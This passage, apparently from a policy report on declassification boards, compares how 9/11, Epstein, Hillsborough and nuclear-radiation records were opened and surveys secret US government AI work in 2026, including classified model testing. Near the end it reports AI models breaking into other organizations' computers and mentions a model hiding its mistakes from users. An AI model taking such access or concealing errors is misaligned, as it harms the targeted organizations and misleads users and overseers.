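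The board held a public meeting with former commissioners in May 2021 and wrote to the president that year. In 2022 it appealed to ISCAP, the declassification appeals panel, for the summary. That November the government released a redacted record of the commission's interview with President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney, but the summary and the other interviews stayed closed. On June 30, 2026 the board wrote to President Trump, and the National Security Council then told ISCAP to review the records. On September 11, the twenty-fifth anniversary of the attacks, the government released the summary and the interviews with Condoleezza Rice, Samuel Berger, Richard Clarke, George Tenet and Michael Scheuer, who had led the CIA's bin Laden unit. The CIA also published the relevant parts of the briefs themselves, which was more than the board had asked for.

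The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) calls the summary's release a direct result of the board's 2022 appeal. The appeal put the document before a panel that could open it, but it had been there for four years, and the records came out less than eleven weeks after the letter to Trump. The anniversary and the White House's interest seem to have mattered more than the strength of the case, which had hardly changed. The release did not include interviews with President Clinton and Vice President Al Gore, which the board lists among the same set of records, and the board says other records still need review.

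### The Epstein files

Jeffrey Epstein, a financier with many powerful friends, died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which President Trump signed on November 19, 2025, gave the Justice Department 30 days to publish its files on him and his associate Ghislaine Maxwell. Most of these were criminal investigation records rather than classified information, but the law is a useful test of what a deadline can do without a board. Because Congress didn't create one, the department that had decided whether to prosecute Epstein also decided which records of those decisions to withhold.

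The Department of Justice released some files in December but missed the deadline for the rest, as WHYY's *Justice Department says it's releasing 3 million pages* notes. On January 30, 2026, it published more than 3 million more pages, which it said brought the total to nearly 3.5 million. More than 500 lawyers and other reviewers had worked on them. No other case here produced so much so quickly, and the Nazi project took years to open a comparable amount.

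The department was supposed to hide the victims' identities and little else, but in its haste it exposed some survivors and concealed information that the act did not protect. Todd Blanche, who had announced the January release as deputy attorney general, later called the exposure of sensitive information "horrible" and "inexcusable". The rushed Kennedy release of March 2025 had similarly exposed Social Security numbers.

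The department also withheld nearly 3 million pages. It said some contained images of child sexual abuse or information about victims, which are good reasons to withhold them, and described others as duplicates or unrelated material. It also withheld about 200,000 pages under legal privileges, including one that protects officials' internal discussions before a decision. Yet the act had specifically ordered the release of internal communications about whether to charge Epstein and his associates. Representative Thomas Massie, who led the effort in the House, said these files mattered more than Epstein's own emails.

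With no board, the dispute went to court. In June 2026 Judge Emmet Sullivan ruled that private parties could enforce the act, and ordered the department to turn over certain records or explain why it had withheld them. ABC News' *DOJ declines to turn over additional Epstein files, says redactions were appropriate* (2026) describes the department's response in July. The department said it had hidden the names on some emails because the senders or recipients were victims. It also said that it had found a 2007 draft indictment with passages already blacked out and could not locate a clean copy, and that it had treated handwritten interview notes as duplicates of the typed reports. All of this may be true, but handwritten notes can differ from the typed report, and nobody independent had compared them. A board's staff could have done so before publication, while a judge could begin only months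 later and only with records that someone knew to ask about.

In November the Republican-led House Oversight Committee criticized the administration for botching the release, according to Scripps News' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026). On December 1 the House voted 419 to 4 for a second act. It would compel further releases and let survivors, state attorneys general and members of Congress sue over files that the department withholds or redacts, according to ABC News' *House overwhelmingly passes 2nd Epstein files transparency bill* (2026). The Senate has not yet voted on it. The new bill still relies on lawsuits after the department has acted, and does not appoint anyone to check the files beforehand.

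### Hillsborough

Britain tried a different approach. In April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield fatally injured 97 Liverpool football supporters. The police blamed drunken fans. An official inquiry soon rejected that story and found that the police had lost control of the crowd, but inquests then returned verdicts of accidental death. The victims' families spent the next two decades pressing for the files.

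In 2010 the government appointed an independent panel under James Jones, the Bishop of Liverpool. It included a doctor, a lawyer, a criminologist and a former head of the national archives. The panel had no statutory powers, so it could not force anyone to hand over documents. But ministers had committed to the fullest possible disclosure without waiting the usual 30 years, and any public body that refused would have faced public anger. The panel examined about 450,000 pages from more than 80 organizations. In September 2012 it published a long report and put the documents online, after showing its findings to the families.

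The experts found things a reader of the files could easily have missed. They compared versions of police officers' statements and found that 164 had been substantially altered, 116 of them to remove or change comments unfavorable to the police. The doctor, Bill Kirkup, reviewed the medical evidence and concluded that 41 of the victims might have lived with better care. The original coroner had refused to hear evidence about events after 3:15 that afternoon, reasoning that nobody could have been saved by then.

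Prime Minister David Cameron apologized on the day the report came out. The High Court quashed the inquest verdicts that December, and in 2016 a new jury found that the victims had been unlawfully killed. Criminal trials achieved much less, and a jury acquitted the officer who had commanded the police at the match.

An American-style records-review board would have released the altered statements and left others to notice the changes. The panel instead told the public what the papers meant, which required readers to trust its judgment more. Publishing the documents alongside the report reduced that problem, because anyone could check the panel's conclusions. Its success may not carry over to intelligence files, because an intelligence agency can claim that disclosure would help a foreign enemy, which a police force could hardly claim about its old witness statements.

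### Which features went with fuller release?

| Records | Who decides on release | Power over a reluctant agency | Deadline | Opened | Cost | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi and Japanese war crimes | Agency heads, advised by officials and three outsiders | Persuasion and reports to Congress | Group's term, extended to 2007 | Over 8.5 million pages | About $30 million | Some passages, and files of the Justice Department's Nazi-hunting office |
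| Civil rights cold cases | Independent board, with appeal to the president | Binding votes, but no penalty for ignoring them | Board closes by January 2027 | 9,081 pages by September 2025 | About $3.7 million by then | 10,082 approved pages; 57,403 awaiting a vote |
| UFO records, under the weaker law | Agencies | None outside the agencies | 25 years after creation, unless the president extends it | A growing collection, with no clear total | No separate total | Whatever agencies postpone |
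| September 11 commission | ISCAP or the president, with advice from the declassification board | Recommendations and appeals | None | 7,000-word summary, interviews and parts of daily briefs | No separate total | Other commission records |
| Epstein | Justice Department | Lawsuits | 30 days | Nearly 3.5 million pages | No total; over 500 reviewers | Nearly 3 million pages |
| Hillsborough | Public bodies and an expert panel | Ministers' backing and public pressure | None in law | Documents from about 450,000 pages examined | No comparable total | Mainly private details |

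Projects with more formal power did not consistently release more pages. The cold case board, the only American board here with binding votes, opened the fewest pages of any project with a reliable count. The Nazi project, run by a group that could not overrule anyone, opened the most. But the Nazi project dealt with huge collections from a war that had ended more than 50 years earlier, while the cold case board has a tiny staff and files that may name living people, so the difference in pages does not show that binding power is useless. Page counts also give a duplicate email the same weight as the memo in which an official decided not to prosecute.

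Nearly every breakthrough involved someone with power over the agency. The CIA gave way to the working group after a senator threatened its director with a hearing, and the September 11 records came out once the White House wanted them released. Ministers supported the Hillsborough panel from the start. The cold case board has had no comparable help in its dispute with the Justice Department, which answers to the president, who would decide any appeal.

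The rules still affected what a sponsor could achieve. DeWine could accuse the CIA of defying the law because the law covered intelligence operations and required evidence of present harm to withhold records. His threat would have been much weaker if the agency had been free to set its own limits, as agencies largely are with UFO records. An agency that controls the scope of the search can also withhold records without having to show that releasing them would hurt anyone. The CIA, for example, tried to narrow the category of war criminals, and the Justice Department set aside Epstein files as duplicates or unrelated.

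Six cases are too few to prove that any of these features caused fuller release, and political pressure makes the cases harder to interpret. Congress seldom orders a search unless many voters or a determined group of families demand one, and the same demand makes agencies more cooperative whatever the law provides. A president can also have records opened without a law. The Freedom of the Press Foundation praises a project that opened 47,000 records on human rights abuses in Argentina. President Obama began the project, and President Trump completed it in 2019.

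Changes within a single case are better evidence, because the subject and the law stay the same. The CIA's reversal in 2005 shows that outside pressure can work when a group has no binding power. Without such pressure, binding power can fail, as it has for the cold case board since March 2025. The Kennedy board had nearly the same powers, but the FBI appealed to the president and usually had to back down, whereas the cold case agencies have found that they can avoid that outcome by not appealing.

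## What do secret nuclear and radiation programs show about opening technical records?

The American nuclear weapons program is the closest precedent for a secret AI program because its managers worked in secret and had to decide how much risk to impose on workers, patients and neighbors. Its records are the first described here that came from a program to build a dangerous technology. Its history also shows how hard it is to publish decisions about risk without publishing instructions for a bomb.

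### A search with the president behind it

In late 1993, news reports described secret experiments in which doctors had injected unsuspecting hospital patients with plutonium. According to *Results of DOE Openness Initiative* (1996), a newsletter article, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department had inherited the nuclear weapons program, released documents that December about radiation experiments from the 1940s and promised to look for more. President Clinton set up a panel to investigate on January 15, 1994, called the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Its 14 members, including its leader, the bioethicist Ruth Faden, were all private citizens. Thirteen were experts in fields such as radiation medicine, history and law, and one represented the general public.

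The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments could not order anyone to release a record. But Clinton told the agencies to give it any document that might help, secret or not, and it reported to a group that included four cabinet secretaries, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence. According to the committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, the search was difficult mainly because nobody knew where to look. Many important papers had been forgotten in collections with no obvious connection to the subject. With help from hundreds of officials, the committee went through hundreds of thousands of documents, and it heard from more than 200 witnesses. It identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments conducted between 1944 and 1974. For most of them it found only fragments, without the subjects' names or the doses they received, so it concentrated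 on eight types of case.

Disorganized records were a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The government later put nearly 300,000 pages online, and officials had to declassify only about 7,000 documents for the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Openness in Government*. Most of the experiments had never been secret, and researchers had published many of them in medical journals. Most involved small amounts of radioactive tracer that probably did adult subjects no physical harm. In 1986, a House subcommittee described 31 of the more troubling experiments and urged the Energy Department to trace and compensate the subjects, but the government did not search all its files until a cabinet secretary and a president wanted it to.

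### Why officials hid the plutonium injections

The clearest evidence about motive concerns the 18 patients whom doctors injected with plutonium during and after the Second World War. The doctors wanted to learn how the body absorbs and excretes the metal so that the government could protect workers who made plutonium bombs. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, former deputy medical director of the wartime bomb project, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it contained nothing that the rules protected.

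The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the program a few weeks later and reversed his recommendation. One of its declassification officers warned in February 1947 that the report left the experimenters and the government open to "a devastating lawsuit". In July, scientists who ran two divisions of Argonne National Laboratory argued that releasing the report would not harm the national interest. The commission still refused to release it, because the patients had not received the plutonium as treatment. The committee describes these events in *The AEC's Reaction*, part of its final report.

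In an April 1947 memorandum, the commission adopted the same reasoning as policy. It told officials to classify as secret, and not release, any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994).

That same month the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, set strict standards for future experiments. Researchers needed some expectation that the patient might benefit, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient had understood and agreed. All 17 plutonium injections carried out by then broke these new rules, and the committee concluded that this was why the injections had to stay secret. Scientists completed a full report on the injections in 1950. Its data became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain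 the report until 1971.

Investigators could establish the motive only because officials had written it down and someone had kept the document, which was found at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee.

Other secrets had a better justification. The government deliberately released radiation into the environment several hundred times, often to test weapons or equipment, and kept the releases secret partly for national security reasons. But it waited far too long to disclose them. The Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that officials did not fully disclose 250 releases near Pueblo Indian lands in New Mexico until 1994.

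The deadliest decision the committee examined concerned the working conditions of uranium miners rather than an experiment. Government scientists studied the miners, who were breathing radon at levels known to be hazardous, but the government neither required ventilation nor adequately warned them. At least several hundred died of lung cancer. An accounting of a secret AI program would look for decisions of this kind.

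### Apology, money and missing files

Clinton received the committee's report on October 3, 1995 and apologized to the subjects and their families. He said officials had hidden the experiments out of "the simple fear of embarrassment", according to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*. In November 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 of the victims, an average of $400,000 each, as Democracy Now! reported in *The US government reaches settlement with victim and their families* (1996). The Clinton administration later announced that it had settled with all 16 families of plutonium subjects who had come forward.

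The committee had recommended compensation only for people from whom the government had hidden the truth to avoid embarrassment or liability, and for people injured by experiments that had no prospect of helping them. It had not recommended paying everyone whom researchers had used without consent. Many subjects and relatives did not trust the government to decide who needed to be told. By December 1996 the Energy Department had answered more than 20,000 requests for information, but for most experiments it had no names to give.

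The committee also wanted stricter rules for any future secret research on people. Every subject would have to give informed consent, with no exceptions, and an independent panel of outsiders with security clearances would have to approve the work. The administration adopted most of the committee's 18 recommendations. Clinton directed agencies to keep all records about classified human experiments permanently. But the administration declined to preserve every notice recording the destruction of government files, because there were too many notices.

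That refusal was understandable, but the committee had often been unable to tell whether an agency had lost a file or destroyed it, because such notices were missing too. In *The Records of Our Past*, the committee reports that the Atomic Energy Commission's intelligence files, which probably covered the deliberate releases and the policy on secrecy, had been subject to purges in the 1970s and as late as 1989. The Department of Veterans Affairs had kept confidential files in case veterans sued over radiation, but nobody could determine what they had contained. Most records of the Navy's radiation laboratory in San Francisco had also vanished. Gabrielle Hecht, a Stanford professor who has studied the site, told the San Francisco Public Press that the cause could have been a deliberate cover-up, a quick way to close the laboratory, or anything in between. The article, *Destroyed Records, Dying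 Witnesses Consign San Francisco Radiation Lab to Obscurity*, adds that later presidents reclassified some of the records on the experiments.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments thought that most of the destruction of records had been routine, and all of it had happened before Clinton appointed the members. Some gaps had other causes. The CIA reported finding no documents about other agencies' experiments, but the committee then found records showing that CIA officers had belonged to Defense Department groups that discussed such experiments. The committee also concluded that officials running secret programs had often failed to create the records that a later accounting would need, and no declassification rule can fix that.

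### Secret from the moment it exists

Most of what the committee wanted to open was medical. Information about the weapons themselves is much harder to release because it falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946. The act defines information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which is secret as soon as it exists, whoever produces it and whether or not an official has classified it. The 25-year rule does not apply to Restricted Data, which stays secret until the government decides to release it.

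A second category, Formerly Restricted Data, remains secret despite its name and also has no automatic release date. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information into it if the information mainly concerns the military use of weapons, such as their explosive power or where the armed forces store them. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Improving Declassification* (2007) recommended treating this category like other military secrets. The Federation of American Scientists expected the change to speed up the release of historical records on nuclear policy considerably.

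### The openness program and its reversal

The radiation records were part of O'Leary's broader effort to open her department's files. In December 1993 she disclosed 204 nuclear tests that the government had never announced. In 1994 the department published how much highly enriched uranium the country had produced, and in 1996 it accounted for 50 years of production and use of plutonium, the other main bomb fuel. None of this would help anyone build a bomb, but it let outsiders check official claims about the size of the stockpile. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Responsible Openness* argued that decades of secrecy had made the public and its elected representatives suspicious of the department, and that this suspicion made the department's work harder.

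The program slowed after O'Leary left. By January 2001 the department had finished a detailed history of its enriched uranium, much like its plutonium history, but it didn't publish it until February 2006, after five years of petitions and appeals under the Freedom of Information Act.

By then, other agencies' mistakes had already led Congress to tighten the rules. Clinton's 1995 order on classification encouraged agencies to open old files in bulk, and some boxes that went onto the open shelves contained nuclear secrets. Reviewers had missed some pages because they weren't properly marked, but others were marked correctly. On October 17, 1998, Clinton signed an amendment sponsored by Senators Jon Kyl and Trent Lott as part of the annual defense bill, according to the History News Network. It required agencies to review records page by page before declassifying them, unless the files were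 "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear secrets, as PolicyRisk's *Title 10 Armed Forces* summarizes the law. The Energy Department also began to re-examine records that were already public.

In its first report to Congress, the Department of Energy (1999) said it had checked about 948,000 pages and found nuclear secrets in documents totaling about 14,890 pages. It had compelling evidence of someone obtaining and using the information in only one case, in which a researcher had learned where the United States kept nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s.

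By the summer of 2006, the department had reviewed over 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million. *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (Aftergood, 2006) cites figures obtained by William Burr of the National Security Archive. Reviewers had found 2,766 documents containing nuclear secrets and withdrawn 6,640 pages. The 1999 figure is larger, apparently because it counted every page of an affected document. The review cost about $3,300 per withdrawn page, nearly a thousand times what the Nazi war crimes project spent per page it opened.

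The amount the reviewers found depended heavily on where they looked. The table compares the overall total with individual reports, using figures from Aftergood's *Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Nuclear Info* (2006), the Federation of American Scientists' *Some 2006 Leftovers*, and two Department of Energy reports, the *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data* (2007) and one on a set of microfilms.

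| Records re-examined | Pages checked | Pages with nuclear secrets | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records, 1999 to mid-2006 | 204 million | 6,640 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Report released January 2006 | over 150,000 | 115 | 1 in 1,300 |
| August 2006 report | over 465,000 | 736 | 1 in 630 |
| November 2006 report | 719,040 | 38 | 1 in 19,000 |
| May 2007 report | 4,031,160 | 1,193 | 1 in 3,400 |
| Microfilm | 2,591,400 | 9 | 1 in 288,000 |

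After the November 2006 report, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that the search had reached "the point of diminishing returns". That was premature, since reviewers found secrets more than five times as often in the next large batch. But the microfilm search plainly withheld too much for what it protected. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted in *Department of Energy Finds 9 Needles in Declassified Haystack* that the department removed seven reels, including another 2,100 harmless pages, to protect nine pages about technology from the 1940s and 1950s.

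Most of the withdrawn pages concerned things like stockpile numbers and old storage sites. A minority described how weapons worked, including the amount of nuclear material and the means of detonating it. The department had a serious argument for protecting these pages even after 50 years, because early designs are simpler than modern ones and would be the most useful to a country or terrorist group trying to build its first bomb. One such page might justify the whole $22 million, though nobody has shown that any adversary found one in the archives.

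Some of the numbers that reviewers hid were already public. Burr (2006), in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, described how the Pentagon had blacked out the size of the Cold War missile force in old documents, although defense secretaries had published those figures at the time, partly to impress the Soviet Union. In September 2006, after an appeal, the Pentagon restored the figures in one set of charts, which came from a public report of 1971.

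### Documents that went back behind the counter

Other agencies were meanwhile removing records from the open shelves of the National Archives for reasons unrelated to the nuclear law. The historian Matthew Aid complained to the Archives in December 2005 and later sent it 15 examples. After the removals became public, the head of the Archives, Allen Weinstein, suspended them until auditors could investigate, according to the National Security Archive.

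The Information Security Oversight Office's *Withdrawal of Records from Public Access at the National Archives* (2006) found that agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records in ten efforts since 1999. The auditors examined 1,353 of these and judged that 64% contained information that still deserved protection, 24% clearly did not, and 12% were doubtful. The agencies were therefore right more often than their critics assumed, but if the sample was typical, they had still wrongly withdrawn thousands of records.

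The Air Force withdrew the most records, 17,702. It was trying to protect certain intelligence sources and methods, but only 4,449 of the records concerned them. It set aside most of the rest so that other agencies could review them. The CIA removed many unclassified documents from one collection of State Department papers to disguise which documents it cared about. Elsewhere, agencies withdrew documents just because they named a senior intelligence official from the 1950s who was probably dead.

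The Archives had cooperated in this under classified agreements with the CIA and the Air Force. Researchers who asked for a missing document could not find out why it was missing. Some already had copies at home, and the Public Interest Declassification Board asked whether they could now be prosecuted for quoting them. It proposed that agencies should have to show clear and convincing harm before withdrawing an open record, and that nobody should suffer for using a document they had obtained lawfully.

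### Can officials publish decisions without publishing designs?

The radiation committee's work suggests that the records people need to judge a secret program can usually be opened without revealing dangerous technical details. Readers can judge the plutonium injections from records of the patients' treatment, the consent rules and the correspondence about lawsuits, none of which explain how to make plutonium explode. Even the technical data they might want, on how the body excretes plutonium, are useful for safety but not for making weapons.

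But weapon design details also appear in files on other subjects. The documents in the Energy Department's 2007 report came from the State Department and the Army. One group of 120 State Department documents, from files that historians would use to study diplomacy, included information on thermonuclear weapon design. More than half of the 515 documents in the report had incorrect markings. Officials could not have separated design details from the rest by sorting folders or trusting the markings. Someone who could recognize a dangerous passage had to read the pages, and could then have removed only that passage.

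The separation also fails when the decision itself is the secret. Stationing nuclear weapons in an allied country was among the most important decisions of the Cold War, and it put that country's people at risk. The Pentagon acknowledged in 1999 that it had kept weapons in Britain and West Germany, then resumed withholding the information. Canada had released its side of its arrangements with Washington while American reviewers were still deleting the American side. The Pentagon's concern about diplomatic harm had some basis, but it had little to do with preventing anyone from building a bomb.

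People who favor disclosure also fear that a single leak of design information could end it. The 1998 law gives them some reason to worry, because Congress slowed declassification for everyone without waiting for proof that an adversary had benefited. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board's report, agencies declassified 204 million pages in fiscal 1997, 193 million in 1998, 127 million in 1999, 75 million in 2000, and 28 million in 2004.

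The law cannot explain all of that decline. Agencies had probably opened the easiest files first, presidents extended the deadlines, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 made officials more cautious. Agencies still opened 100 million pages in fiscal 2001. The nuclear mistakes were numerous and sometimes careless, so they are weak evidence about what one isolated error would do. But they show that Congress tolerates fewer mistakes with weapons information than with other secrets. The auditors of the 2006 withdrawals pointed out that Clinton's order had never assumed "zero defects". A board opening technical records would be unwise to count on the same tolerance, and would do better to pay for expert screening before release than to search millions of pages afterwards.

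### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The government owned the nuclear weapons program, even though contractors and universities did much of the work. But private companies build most frontier AI models for their own purposes. Under the rules the Energy Department described in its response to the radiation committee, a contractor's data become federal records only if the contractor delivers them to the government or the government has legal control of them. The radiation search ran into a similar problem, because private hospitals and universities held many of the subjects' names and privacy rules kept officials from seeing them. For AI, the records missing from government files could include the main safety tests.

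AI secrets may lose their value much sooner than nuclear secrets, which have stayed dangerous for an unusually long time. But someone with a model's weights needs only computing power to use them, whereas someone with a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which is very hard.

The radiation committee had another advantage that an AI board might lack. It investigated decisions made 20 to 50 years earlier, and Clinton remarked in his apology that the leaders who had made them were no longer there to take responsibility. He could condemn them with little political backlash. If a public accounting of secret AI programs came after ten years, some of the people who had approved the risks might still be in office.

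## Which government AI work is secret now?

By late 2026 the United States government was doing three kinds of AI work largely out of public view. It was adapting AI models for classified networks, testing private companies' frontier models before release, and deciding with those companies how agencies could use the models and with what safeguards. The public evidence is limited to a few presidential orders, officials' remarks to reporters, some contract papers that a news site got by suing, and accounts from unnamed sources.

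Much of this work is hidden without being classified. Officials have to justify classifying a document, but they don't need a reason to leave one unpublished, at least until someone requests it. If the law governing a future board covered only classified records, the board would miss much of this hidden work.

### Models for classified networks

The main public document is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June. It directs the military and the intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Agencies may customize commercial or open-source models, or build their own where a commercial product would not meet their security or mission needs. The memorandum also orders plans for high-security computing centers and a test range for national security AI, and requires agencies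 to set up exchanges for sharing models and data across secure networks.

Agencies therefore have permission to build models in secret and may soon have the computers to do it, but that is not evidence that any of them has trained a frontier model. The public record suggests that they adapt commercial models instead. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), an article in The Intercept, reports that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes of their models. OpenAI's deal was worth up to $200 million over two years.

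The Pentagon now runs commercial frontier models in classified systems as well as on GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform. It first relied on a single company, Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out certain uses connected with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, and the company went to court.

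On September 10, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Users of the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and intelligence, had switched months earlier. Michael said they preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He is a party to the dispute, and outsiders cannot check the comparison because the Pentagon has not published any tests of these models on classified work.

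The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was meanwhile using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the blacklisting, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026). It is unclear whether Michael's 90% included the NSA. The June memorandum at least creates a written record of such cases. Under it, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Agency heads must report each exception in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. A future board could ask for those reports by name.

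A declassification board would have trouble finding out who was in charge of the Pentagon's AI work. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) found in late November that the leadership page on the office's redesigned website named only the head, Cameron Stanley, and his deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had listed other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven program or describe the office's other senior positions.

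An unnamed source told Vincent that the Maven director appointed in August had already left the post and that several other senior jobs were empty. Vacancies might explain some of the missing names, but not why the office stopped publishing its structure. The Pentagon has not claimed that the information is classified. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". A board trying to find out who had approved a deployment would start with an organization chart.

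### Tests of private companies' models

The government's program for testing frontier models is based on a White House executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order cites the president's general authority but no particular statute. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to create a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

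A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period ends when the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the public release that news reports generally give as the end point. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. All of this is voluntary, and the order says nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing system.

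The order mentions only cyber capabilities. A model that hid its mistakes from users, like the one in the earlier example, might never meet the test if it was poor at hacking. Officials may be testing for other dangers, but the published text does not require them to.

Officials said they had finished the detailed rules, called the framework, by the order's deadline of August 1. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which the administration kept private anyway. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". When the White House presented the final text to companies a few days later, it did not let them scan or photograph it, so they relied largely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting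 guidelines* (2026). Its sources also said the framework gave companies no process for publicly reporting harm that a model caused before its release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirms that the text was still unpublished on September 10.

There is no public list of participants either. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the August briefing, and *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) adds Google. Attending a briefing does not commit a company to anything. Later that month, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said his agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official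 says*).

The firmest evidence of participation comes from separate testing agreements that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May. The White House left open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, out of its own program, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* suggests this could change.

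The Commerce center used to publish findings from its tests. In May it was competing with the spy agencies over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). In June, after Trump signed the order, officials told the center to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about it on June 26 (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

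The pause was still in effect more than four months later. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), another version of the same report, says that White House officials had recently asked the center's staff to report to them informally. The center, like the Pentagon's office, now has "Super Intelligence" in its name.

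### Has the government stopped any models?

The government has done so publicly at least once, in June 2026, when it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Forlini says the controls "effectively" took the models off the market. Officials and the company worked on the models' security before Anthropic made them available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model. The testing program may be voluntary, but every company in it knows that the government can use other laws against a model it dislikes. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in an interview with Semafor.

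There may have been other cases. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote on December 6 that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows. VandeHei leaves most of the sources unnamed and doesn't name the models, which could include those in the June cases. If the claim is true, these rejections are safety decisions that no public document records and that a delayed accounting would have to cover.

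VandeHei's article also describes a dispute over encryption, the mathematics that protects private messages and bank transfers. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce center that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on problems that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal the results. The matter stayed private for months, and it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

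In early December the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic then announced that researchers at each company had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate danger and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The White House circulated their statement along with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) had reported in October that Trump chose Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI.

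The request to pause is still unconfirmed. The NSA replied that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA might not consider a pause in one dangerous line of work to be slowing technology down, so its statement doesn't contradict the report. To judge whether officials handled the episode well, the public would need to know when each company first warned the government, what the government asked for in return, whether anyone refused, and why the public warning came in December rather than in August.

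### Safety measures and contract terms

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then reported three similar incidents, and Meta became the third major developer to make such a disclosure (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By August 5, the White House was working with the companies on safety measures that it did not disclose (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Defense One). Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", while technology companies suggested ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026), a second version of the article, says the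 process could influence how companies develop advanced AI and how people use it.

Some of the topics can be inferred from the June order, which says the framework should cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure. All of these concern protecting the model and its owner while the government has access to the model. It is not public whether any company also promised to change how it trains or contains its models, which would be the more important promise after a summer of break-ins.

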